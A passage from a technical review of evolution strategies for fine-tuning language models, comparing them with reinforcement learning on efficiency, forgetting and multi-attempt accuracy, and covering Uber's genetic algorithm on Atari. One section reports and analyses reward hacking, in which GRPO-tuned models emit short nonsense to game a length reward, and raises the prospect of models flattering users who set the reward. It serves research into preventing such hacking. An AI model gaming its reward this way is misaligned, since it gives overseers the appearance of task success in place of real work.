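The first term is progress along the gradient. The second is progress lost to overshooting and to random error in the ten weights that matter. The total number of weights doesn't appear because noise in the other 999,990 doesn't affect fitness. With 30 pairs, the best learning rate is 30/41, or about 0.73, and one update removes 73% of the shortfall on average. That update has a cosine similarity of less than 0.01 with the gradient and moves the parent about 134 units in directions that don't affect fitness. If all million weights mattered equally, k would be a million and the best update would remove only 0.003% of the shortfall.

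Learning can therefore be fast despite a low cosine when most directions are flat. Drift in those directions is harmless here only because it does not affect anything F measures. In a language model, such drift may affect abilities that the reward does not measure.

Independent evidence suggests that fine-tuning needs few directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that common pretrained models have a very low intrinsic dimension. This means that adjusting a small set of numbers, each of which controls a fixed combination of weights, can work as well as adjusting every weight separately. Malladi and colleagues cite work in which fewer than 200 such numbers were enough. *Neural Thickets* (2026) mentions a model that learned mathematical reasoning tasks through updates to only 13 parameters.

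These results show that good solutions are easy to reach from the pretrained weights, but not that noise in all the other directions is harmless, which ES with a small population requires. A task could be solvable by moving along 200 directions even if random movement along the remaining billions ruined the model.

### Effective rank and MeZO

Malladi and colleagues addressed the effect of noise more directly, using a quantity called effective rank. For the Hessian H of the loss, it is the trace, or total curvature, divided by the largest curvature in any direction:

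$$r \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{tr} H}{\lVert H\rVert}.$$

In the quadratic example, ten directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest have none, so r is 10. If each of the other 999,990 directions had a curvature of 0.00001, r would rise to about 20. Many slightly curved directions can therefore add as much to r as a few sharply curved ones. Malladi and colleagues proved that when the effective rank near the current weights is at most r, the slowdown compared with gradient descent grows with r/n rather than d/n.

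MeZO (memory-efficient zeroth-order optimiser) uses one mirrored pair per update and reconstructs its noise from a random seed. It has been applied to models with up to 66 billion weights. On OPT-13B, which has 13 billion weights, the best of three MeZO variants came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning with backpropagation, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. MeZO ran for 20,000 updates, 32 times as many as the 625 used with backpropagation. In the worst case, a single pair could need 13 billion times as many.

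Malladi and colleagues did not measure the effective rank of these models, because that would have taken too much computation. They relied on studies of other trained networks, in which most curvatures are close to zero and a few are much larger. Their own experiments offer indirect support for a low effective rank. If the number of weights were the obstacle, MeZO should have been much faster when it trained a small set of added parameters instead of all the weights, but it was not.

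The theory also assumes that the model has already trained for many steps on a task similar to the fine-tuning task. In practice, MeZO worked only when the researchers phrased each task as a prompt, which makes the task resemble the text prediction that the model learned in pretraining.

### Coarse rewards and small populations

MeZO needed one pair of copies per update, while Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute most of this gap to the reward and its normalisation. MeZO mainly used cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which depends on the probability given to the correct output. Almost any change to the weights changes that probability slightly, so two copies practically never tie. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is much coarser. On a batch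 of 16 questions, the scores of two copies can differ only in steps of 1/16, and they often tie, which gives no information about which way to move the weights.

Cho and Han estimate the probability of a tie as

$$q \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p_0(1-p_0)(1-\rho)}},$$

where B is the number of questions in the batch, p₀ is the model's accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' successes on individual questions. Ties are common when the batch is small, when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, and when the copies succeed on the same questions.

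They checked the formula on three Qwen-2.5 models and GSM8K, using 200 mirrored pairs per setting and no training. For the model with 1.5 billion weights and a batch of 16, the formula predicts that 18.6% of pairs will tie, and the measured rate was 19%. At the measured rate, two pairs would both tie in 3.6% of updates. In all 12 settings, five or fewer pairs were enough for a 95% chance of at least one useful comparison.

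Ties alone therefore can't explain a need for 30 copies. Cho and Han's other explanation is normalisation. They trained three models with two pairs per update on GSM8K and on TREC, a question-classification task. When they converted the differences between paired copies to z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations. With the raw differences, accuracy improved in five combinations and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K. The model with 1.5 billion weights reached about 55% on GSM8K this way.

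With only two pairs, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, whatever the size of the differences. If one copy beats its mirror image by one question and another beats its own by two, normalising turns these differences into −1 and +1, so the update moves away from the better copy in the first pair. The normalised update also stays the same size when the copies' scores are close, whereas the raw update shrinks.

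The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of normalisation, because Cho and Han used the same learning rate for both versions. Their formula implies that a typical raw difference for the 1.5-billion-weight model was about 0.13, so the raw updates were roughly a seventh as long as the normalised ones. A lower learning rate might also have prevented some of the collapses. Qiu and colleagues calculate z-scores from the rewards of single copies, not from differences between pairs, so subtracting the average removes only what all the copies have in common. Cho and Han show that two pairs can be enough for a capable model, though they don't claim that two always suffice. Their results don't show that Qiu and colleagues could have used far fewer than 30 copies.

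MeZO's results fit the part of the explanation about coarse rewards. When Malladi and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with accuracy and still used a single pair of perturbed copies, RoBERTa-large's score fell only slightly on one sentiment task, from 93.3% to 92.7%, but dropped from 94.3% to 68.6% on TREC.

Normalisation can also help, as Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, where z-scores led to higher training rewards. They did not score copies in mirrored pairs, so their raw rewards still contained a large part that every copy shared. Z-scoring removes that part, which probably explains much of the improvement. Cho and Han's mirrored pairs had already cancelled it.

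### Whether larger models need larger populations

If only a few directions matter, and their number doesn't grow with the model, a population that works for a small model should also work for a large one. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, using Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. Their group includes Qiu, so it is not independent of the original work. For each model, task and noise level, they scored 240 random perturbations and estimated how much the best of N would improve the reward. The improvement levelled off at around 30 to 40 perturbations on all three tasks, and larger models did not need more.

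The levelling off is weak evidence because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the best of N random draws shows diminishing returns for almost any quantity. On a straight slope, half of all random directions lead uphill in any number of dimensions, and the best of 30 improves the reward by about twice the typical change. Stronger evidence is that the best of 30 still improved every model when the noise was small enough. If total curvature had grown in proportion to the number of weights, noise of a fixed size would have done more damage to larger models. ES also averages its perturbations instead of keeping the best one, so this test measures whether good perturbations are available, not how well ES would train.

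Ba and colleagues ran the training itself, using ES on GSM8K with four population sizes. The table shows the smoothed reward after 300 updates.

| Model | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3 billion weights | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

Reducing the number of copies from 64 to 16 worsened the smallest model's result by 0.035, but worsened the other two models' results by only 0.005 and 0.003. Ba and colleagues conclude that larger models need smaller populations. They suggest that larger models contain more small groups of weights whose adjustment would improve performance on the task, so random noise is more likely to hit one.

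This trend is partly due to the larger models having little left to learn. The maximum reward is 1, and using 16 copies instead of 64 increased the shortfall from that maximum by 7.5%, 3.3% and 3.1% in the three models. By this measure, the number of copies needed falls between the first two models and then barely changes. Eight copies were also too few for the largest model, whose reward slipped from 0.891 to 0.890 between updates 100 and 300 but rose with 64 copies. The experiment is good evidence that the number of copies needed doesn't grow with model size over this range, but much weaker evidence that it shrinks.

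Small populations also cause a problem later in training. Liang and colleagues found that the training reward often rose, peaked and then fell with both ES and GRPO. They reproduced the pattern in a quadratic model with 128 directions, 16 of which had 20 times the curvature of the rest. The reward first improves quickly along the sharply curved directions. Meanwhile, noise pushes the weights away from the optimum along the flatter directions, where training corrects the error only slowly.

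In this model, the noise in each update has a constant size, much as it does with z-scores. If the learning rate is small, noise in every curved direction eventually lowers fitness by about the same amount, because it spreads further where the landscape is flatter. The loss takes 20 times as long to build up in a direction with a twentieth of the curvature. Noise therefore does little harm in nearly flat directions only if the run is short, though it never lowers fitness in exactly flat ones. Liang and colleagues suggest stopping near the peak, or reducing the noise or adding copies as training goes on.

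### Low-rank noise and very large populations

Other researchers have worked on making large populations faster to run. Ordinary ES noise is slow on a GPU because the GPU has to load each copy's weights from memory separately. Qiu and colleagues limit the slowdown by having each copy answer hundreds of questions, but that would not help a trainer who wanted a different copy for every answer.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues solve this with a method called EGGROLL. Most of a network's weights belong to matrices. For a matrix M with m rows and n columns, EGGROLL builds the noise from two thin random matrices, A with m rows and r columns, and B with n rows and r columns:

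$$E \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,AB^{\top}.$$

The number of columns r is the rank of the noise, and Sarkar and colleagues found that a rank of 1 works well. The noise for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. For an input u, the output of the perturbed layer is

$$u\,(M+\sigma E)^{\top} \;=\; uM^{\top} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}\,(uB)\,A^{\top}.$$

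The first term uses the parent's weights, so the GPU can compute it for the whole population in one large multiplication. The second differs between copies but takes little computation. With a rank of 1, uB is a single number, and the GPU only has to multiply it by one column of random numbers. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of running the unperturbed model on a large batch. It trained models with billions of weights about a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES when the population was large.

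EGGROLL updates the parent as if its low-rank noise were Gaussian, which introduces an error. With a rank of 1, each entry of E is the product of two random numbers, so extreme values are more common than in Gaussian noise, and every row is a multiple of the same row. The researchers proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/r when fitness is bounded, and that it vanishes at a fixed rank as the network grows, provided that σ shrinks fast enough and the landscape is sufficiently smooth. The update can have a higher rank than the noise because it adds up many different noise matrices.

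In tests on 16 reinforcement learning tasks, EGGROLL did better than OpenAI's version of ES on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two. It also scored higher than GRPO when used to fine-tune a language model with seven billion weights on GSM8K. EGGROLL generated 8,192 answers at once, while GRPO could generate only 256 on the same eight GPUs. The researchers chose RWKV-7, a recurrent model whose memory use does not grow with text length, which leaves more room for perturbed copies. Because the comparison is with GRPO, it doesn't show whether ES needed so many copies.

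### Pretraining without backpropagation

Sarkar and colleagues found a clearer need for large populations in pretraining, where a network starts from random weights. They designed a small recurrent network, EGG, with six layers and a width of 256. It stores every weight as an eight-bit integer and has no explicit non-linear functions. Its non-linearity comes from eight-bit arithmetic, which cuts off values that are too large. Backpropagation is awkward in such a network, but ES only has to run it. They trained EGG to predict text from the MiniPile collection one character at a time. Each update used 16 text sequences, and the population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576 copies, all on a single GPU.

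The best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 8 for guessing all 256 possible bytes with equal probability. A transformer with the same number of layers, width and batch size, trained with backpropagation, reached 3.58. The largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as this baseline. A population of two, similar to MeZO's single pair, did much worse than larger populations on the same amount of text.

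The result shows that ES can pretrain a small language model, but its win over backpropagation was not like-for-like. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer used plain SGD, whereas developers normally train transformers with Adam or a similar optimiser. The comparison also fixed the amount of text per update, which favours a method that can use more computation on the same text. Sarkar and colleagues present this as an advantage when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

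Pretraining has to get more information from the scores than fine-tuning does. Malladi and colleagues point out that a complete MeZO run on a model with 66 billion weights can be stored in less than 0.1 MB, because one random seed and 20,000 two-byte numbers are enough to reconstruct the result from the original weights. Those few numbers can redirect abilities that the model already has, but a randomly initialised network has none to redirect. The low effective rank that Malladi and colleagues assume for a pretrained model may not apply to it either.

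If pretraining does depend on most of the weights, even a million copies would be few for a large model. A transformer the size of the baseline has roughly five million weights, and the alignment formula gives a cosine of about 0.4 with a million independent directions. With seven billion weights and the same population, the cosine falls to about 0.012, and raising it back to 0.4 would take more than a billion copies per update.

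## How models tuned by evolution strategies differ from models tuned by reinforcement learning

Two fine-tuned models can score equally well on their training task but behave differently elsewhere. Researchers have compared models tuned by evolution strategies with models tuned by reinforcement learning on reward hacking, loss of earlier abilities, and how many problems they can solve given several attempts.

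### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a reward that depended only on how short its answers were, so short nonsense could score as well as a short correct answer. They also measured each tuned model's KL divergence from the original, which is 0 when the two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. GRPO can penalize this divergence, with strength β, but the ES runs had no such penalty.

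The table gives averages and standard deviations over four runs of 1,000 updates.

| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None seen |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None seen |
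| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None seen |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None seen |

When GRPO hacked the reward, the model produced short strings of nonsensical symbols instead of words. Qiu and colleagues left the hacked runs out of the averages, so the first two rows describe only GRPO's better runs. This may be why GRPO's divergence looks lower without a penalty than with one. ES earned similar rewards with less divergence, and its results varied much less between runs.

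This evidence comes from one task and one model, with few runs. If ES hacked the reward in a quarter of runs, eight runs would still all be free of hacking about 10% of the time. A forum post about the work, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, mentions "a couple of examples" of hacking by ES, though far fewer than with reinforcement learning. That conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' statement that they saw none.

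### Whether a hack has good neighbours

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that ES optimizes a smoothed objective, which averages the reward over nearby points in weight space. They argue that the neighbours of a hacked solution usually score badly, so ES tends not to settle on it. The second is that GRPO samples every token at random, and each sample is another chance to find a symbol that hacks the reward.

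They could test the first explanation by adding noise with σ = 0.001 to the weights of the GRPO-trained models that had hacked the reward, then scoring the results. If the models still produced short nonsense, the explanation would be wrong. They do not report such a test, and they call their wider account of how smoothing helps ES a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. They also cite Lehman and colleagues for the claim that ES is inherently less prone to reward hacking, but that study measured tolerance of weight noise.

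Reward hacks may not be fragile in general. Printing the same symbol whatever the question is such simple behaviour that it may well survive small changes to a model's weights. Mania and colleagues' random search, which also adds noise to the weights, repeatedly found humanoids that earned points by standing still, so enough of the nearby weight settings evidently scored well too.

The second explanation seems more plausible, partly because the ES copies answer by greedy decoding. If the original model gives a nonsense reply 1% of the time, GRPO, which samples thousands of answers, will soon draw that reply, reward it and make it more probable. An ES copy gives the nonsense reply only if the noise has made it the most probable one. On this account, ES is less likely to find the hack but no more likely to reject it once found. The protection would then be weak against hacks close to the model's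 normal behaviour, such as flattering a user whose approval sets the reward.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to the direction of the weight updates. In its mathematics experiments, the main directions of the weight changes shifted much more in runs that hacked the reward than in clean runs. Restricting the gradients to directions taken from clean training delayed the hacking. If this explanation is right, trainers can reduce hacking without smoothing the reward or giving up backpropagation.

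*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic, based on small grid worlds adapted for language models. It argues that hacking results structurally from optimising an imperfect reward with a capable model, and that standard fixes to exploration and credit assignment may not be enough. ES differs from GRPO in both respects, since it explores by changing weights and gives each copy of the model one score for everything it does. If the argument extends to ES, the result with short answers is unlikely to hold for rewards in general.

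### Losing earlier abilities

Abdi and colleagues reported the opposite kind of result in January 2026, with ES doing more damage than GRPO. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

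They linked this to the size and spread of the weight changes. After 500 updates, the straight-line distance between the tuned and original weights was about 1,000 times as large for the ES model as for the GRPO model. About 95% of the GRPO model's weights had changed by less than a millionth, whereas nearly all of the ES model's weights had changed by more than that.

In these measurements, drift and forgetting occurred together in one model, with one training task and one test of earlier ability. GRPO's KL penalty could also have protected the model. Hoy and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiment by switching the penalty off. They trained Qwen3-4B on their four tasks one after another, starting with Countdown, with 100 ES updates per task. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether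 a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

Models tuned with ES also lost more accuracy on earlier tasks than models tuned with GRPO. Averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy with ES fell from 74.5% to 64.9% while the model trained on the other three tasks, though the final figure varied widely between runs. With GRPO, it rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and did not fall with GRPO. Training for 300 updates per task instead of 100 increased ES's losses on earlier tasks.

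### Drift from a noisy estimate

Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes as a random walk. Each update adds noise even in directions that don't affect the reward. With z-scored rewards, this noise moves each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of α/√N, where N is the number of copies. Over T updates of a model with d weights, the expected squared distance from the original is

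$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 \;=\; \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with about four billion weights. For the first 100 updates, the formula gives a distance of 86.6 (a squared distance of 7,500), and they measured 87.3. For all 400 updates, it gives 173.2, and they measured 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore what ES would have produced with random rewards. The GRPO model had moved only 1.84 by the end. Its changes were also concentrated in far fewer directions, with an average stable rank (a measure of how many directions a matrix of changes effectively uses) of 60 to 103, compared with about 1,100 for ES.

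This drift can harm abilities that the reward doesn't measure. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights in the direction that ES had changed them, scores on MMLU and IFEval fell much as they did in random directions. Moving the weights in GRPO's direction did more damage per unit of distance, but GRPO moves them a far shorter distance.

The formula also implies that using more copies reduces the drift, even if σ and the learning rate stay the same. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab, including Qiu, tested this in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

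| Copies per update | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 |

With 256 copies, the average loss disappeared and Countdown accuracy was slightly higher. This is strong evidence that the forgetting came from noise in the estimate, since all three versions perturb weights and optimize the same smoothed objective. It also weakens Abdi and colleagues' emphasis on distance, because going from 30 to 256 copies cuts the expected drift only about threefold, which would still leave an ES model many times further from the original than a GRPO model.

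A larger population of model copies takes more compute, so Schweighofer and colleagues propose anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their original values during training. They report that it protected earlier abilities about as well as a large population did, with no loss of accuracy on the trained task.

They also argue that ES causes temporary drift instead of permanent forgetting. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates and then recovered completely. But averaged over their three runs with 30 copies, it was still 8.2 points down at the end, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points. Some runs evidently don't recover, so a trainer can't rely on the drift being temporary.

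How much a model forgets also depends on the training task. When Schweighofer and colleagues trained models on GSM8K or on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, ES caused no marked loss on average. GRPO caused a marked average loss when the training task was ProofWriter, mostly because the model got worse at GSM8K. Across several models and two training tasks, the median change in earlier abilities was −2.5 points for ES with 30 copies and +0.3 for GRPO. Both methods produced large gains and large losses in individual cases.

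### The August 2026 reply

Ba and colleagues challenged the link between drift and forgetting. They tuned four models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights, three on GSM8K and one on harder mathematics. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but the models did not broadly lose other abilities. On five tasks that the GSM8K models had not trained on, average single-answer accuracy changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points with ES and by a slightly better +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 with GRPO.

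Ba and colleagues attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting, since that study trained on only 200 examples. The experiments at Cognizant count against this explanation, because Schweighofer and colleagues also used 200 examples but saw no marked average loss from ES on GSM8K, and the loss on Countdown vanished when they added copies. Ba and colleagues never trained on Countdown, the task on which ES causes the most forgetting, so their choice of task may explain the disagreement better than the number of examples.

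They also tested how much of the change in the weights mattered. For each model, they restored the original value of every weight that had changed by less than 0.0015. In three of the models, this undid 92% to 93% of the changes, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. They conclude that the benefits of ES come from a small set of larger changes, mostly in the attention layers and in the normalisation weights that rescale signals inside the network. GRPO's largest changes were in the weights that handle input and output tokens.

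This supports the claim that most of the movement does nothing for the trained task. It is weaker evidence that the large changes form a special set, because random drift also produces a few large changes and many small ones. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the largest 7.5% of the changes make up about 41% of the squared distance. If the changes were normally distributed, the largest 7.5% would make up about 37%. Undoing the same share of changes at random would show whether size matters.

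### Solving a problem in several attempts

Users can also ask a model the same question many times and keep an answer that passes a check, such as a proof that a program can verify. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It can rank models differently from pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer. Suppose model A always solves one of two problems and never the other, while model B solves each of them 10% of the time. Model A has the higher pass@1, at 50% compared with 10%. With 32 attempts at each problem, model A stays at 50%, but model B reaches 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%.

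GRPO tends to improve pass@1 by making a model's answers more alike, which can eliminate correct answers that the original model gave only rarely. Two papers from August 2026 report that ES mostly avoids this. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, using 32 copies of the model for ES and groups of 8 answers for GRPO. The table shows average percentage scores. The first three models, which were trained on GSM8K, were tested on six tasks, and the last was tested on four mathematics tests.

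| Model | Pass@1: original | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: original | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

With every model, GRPO scores higher on one attempt and ES scores higher on 32 attempts. The margins at 32 attempts are small, from 0.9 to 3.4 points, and some of the tests are poor measures of coverage. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing would give a pass@32 of over 99.9%, and a higher score can just mean more varied guessing. Without GPQA and the other multiple-choice test, ES still leads GRPO by 1 to 3 points on the three models trained on GSM8K. The lead on the DeepSeek model is less certain because two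 of its four tests have only 30 problems each, and ES solves one more problem than GRPO on one of them and one fewer on the other.

Training with ES and then GRPO gave mixed results. On the DeepSeek model, it raised pass@32 to 79.2% and kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1. On the Llama model, it scored 76.5%, lower than GRPO alone.

*Beyond the Best Guess*, from Cognizant AI Lab, covers more models and up to 128 attempts. On six models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights, trained on GSM8K, ES typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts and scored higher beyond that, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts. The researchers also tuned models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights on harder mathematics and again found higher pass@k for ES. They compared these with models released by other groups, so differences in the training recipes may explain part of the gap.

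Compared with the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ES gained 84 problems and lost 24 over three sets of mathematics problems, while the released reinforcement learning model gained 52 and lost 106. In more than a quarter of its losses, the reinforcement learning model gave almost the same wrong answer every time. ES's wrong answers were more varied, which helps when no checker is available and the user takes the most common answer. As the number of attempts rose, ES overtook reinforcement learning in the accuracy of the most common answer too.

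These losses seem to conflict with the finding that ES forgets more than GRPO. But the forgetting studies mostly tested one answer per problem on tasks unrelated to training, where random drift does harm, while the coverage studies mainly sampled many answers to problems like those in training.

### Separating the possible causes

ES and GRPO differ in more than whether they use backpropagation. GRPO samples answers at random, limits each update, usually uses Adam, and often includes a KL penalty. The size of σ and the noise from using few copies of the model are specific to ES. Comparing the two complete methods can't show which of these differences matters.

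Perturbing weights instead of actions would make little difference by itself. If σ were very small, the number of copies very large and the answers sampled in the same way, ES would follow the gradient of the average reward, as REINFORCE does, and should narrow a model's answers just as much. Ba and colleagues prove that sampling one answer from each of several copies is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as sampling the same number from a single model with the copies' average success rate. With two copies that succeed 20% and 60% of the time, the chance is 68%, compared with 64% for two tries by a model that succeeds 40% of the time. But ES discards the copies, and the parent model has this advantage only under further conditions, including that its success rates stay close to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies.

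Greedy decoding may matter more for coverage. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. It already earns the full reward under greedy decoding, so making the correct answer more probable helps little, except as a margin against weight noise. Under random sampling it earns 0.6 on average, and GRPO keeps pushing the probability of the correct answer towards 1. The ES runs in *Beyond the Best Guess* used Qiu and colleagues' code, whose published version scores greedy answers. Running ES with sampled answers would test both this explanation and whether greedy decoding prevents reward hacking.

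A trainer could isolate the effect of the smoothed objective by changing σ while holding the learning rate and the number of copies fixed, which would leave the expected drift unchanged. Qiu and colleagues raised σ and the learning rate together between their two settings for short answers, so comparing those settings doesn't isolate the effect. A trainer could also run GRPO with noise in the weights, which would add smoothing without the errors of a 30-copy estimate.

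Noise in the estimate is the easiest cause to isolate. Schweighofer and colleagues isolated its effect on forgetting by changing only the number of copies, and the same experiment would work for reward hacking and coverage. A trainer could also add random noise to GRPO's updates until its weights drifted as far as those of ES, much as Zhang and colleagues did with SGD on handwritten digits. For coverage, it would also help to stop GRPO once it matched ES's pass@1, because GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more in Ba and colleagues' results, and that extra improvement may account for some of its lost coverage.

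## How Uber's truncation-based genetic algorithm works and performs

An evolution strategy uses its perturbed copies for one update and then discards them. The genetic algorithm that Such and colleagues published in 2017 keeps the best copies and makes the next generation from them. It starts with a population of N networks with independent random weights, and each generation runs as follows:

1. Score every network and rank the population.
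2. Make the top T networks parents. The rest leave no offspring.
3. Produce N − 1 children. For each child, pick one of the T parents at random with equal chances, copy its weights θ, and add fresh Gaussian noise to get θ + σε.
4. Carry the best network over unchanged as the Nth member, a practice called elitism.

Suppose N is 4, T is 2, and the networks are versions of the toy network from the earlier sections, whose two weights should multiply to 5. The weights (2, 3) have a fitness of −1, (1.5, 3) have −0.25, and (1, 1) and (3, 3) both have −16. The first two become parents. The next generation contains (1.5, 3) unchanged and three children, which might be (1.9, 2.8) from the first parent and (1.7, 3.1) and (1.4, 3.1) from the second. The children's fitnesses are −0.10, −0.07 and −0.44, so (1.7, 3.1) and (1.9, 2.8) are the next parents. The two lines of descent stay separate until one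 dies out. The GA makes no further use of the two networks that scored −16, whereas ES would have moved its parent away from their noise.

On Atari, σ was 0.002 and each generation had the elite plus 1,000 children from 20 parents, an average of 50 children per parent. The games start with a random number of idle moves, and a single lucky game could make a mediocre network the elite. Such and colleagues therefore ran the top ten candidates for 30 more episodes each and kept the one with the highest average score as the elite. They selected the other parents by their score in a single game.

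### Storing a network as a list of seeds

The Atari network had over four million weights, or about 16 MB at four bytes each. Sending a thousand of these networks between machines every generation would be slow. Such and colleagues avoided this by storing each network as the random seed that produced its first ancestor, followed by one seed for every mutation since. A machine rebuilds the network by generating the initial weights and adding the mutations in order.

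Each seed is a 28-bit position in a large table of random numbers, so a lineage of 300 generations takes about 1 kB to store. The list of seeds grows with each generation, but its length doesn't depend on the size of the network. This encoding made the final Atari networks 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller. It can't compress networks trained another way, because they have no list of mutations to store.

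The GA also ran slightly faster than ES, because it doesn't have to average thousands of noise vectors and its mutated networks behaved differently enough from one another without virtual batch normalisation. An Atari run took about an hour on 720 processor cores, or about four hours on one desktop with 48 cores and four GPUs.

### Thirteen Atari games

Such and colleagues compared the GA with published scores for ES, A3C and DQN (deep Q-network), which uses backpropagation to train a network to predict the future reward of each action. They chose 13 games, some because ES had done well or badly on them and the rest in alphabetical order. The GA trained on a billion frames of each game, as ES had, and its score is the median of five runs. The table also includes random search, which generates untrained networks and keeps the best.

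| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 978 | 264 | 112 | 143 | 263 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 4,475 | 1,562 | 1,307 | 1,661 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
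| Gravitar | 473 | 304 | 805 | 431 | 476 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 |

Excluding random search, DQN, ES and the GA each had the best score on three games, and A3C had the best score on four. The GA beat ES on six games and lost to it on seven, often by a wide margin. It scored about 12 times as much as ES on Frostbite, while ES scored about 17 times as much as the GA on Atlantis. When Such and colleagues ran the GA for six billion frames, its score rose on every game and it passed ES on two more, though it still scored only 129,167 on Atlantis.

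The comparison is only approximate. DQN trained on only 200 million frames because that took seven to ten days. Only A3C was scored on games that started from positions taken from human play. Such and colleagues also chose the GA's settings from 36 candidates by testing them on six of the 13 games. They regard the game-by-game differences as preliminary and conclude only that the four methods performed roughly equally well.

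### What random search revealed

In some games, the GA overtook the other methods very early. Its median score passed DQN's final score in the first generation on Skiing and Venture, and in the third on Frostbite. The first generation consists of random networks not yet subject to selection, so evolution can't have produced the GA's early lead on Skiing and Venture.

Such and colleagues gave random search about the same number of frames as the GA. The GA scored higher on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine, so repeated selection and mutation improved on random sampling. The improvement ranged from about 10% on Assault and Gravitar to nearly fourfold on Frostbite.

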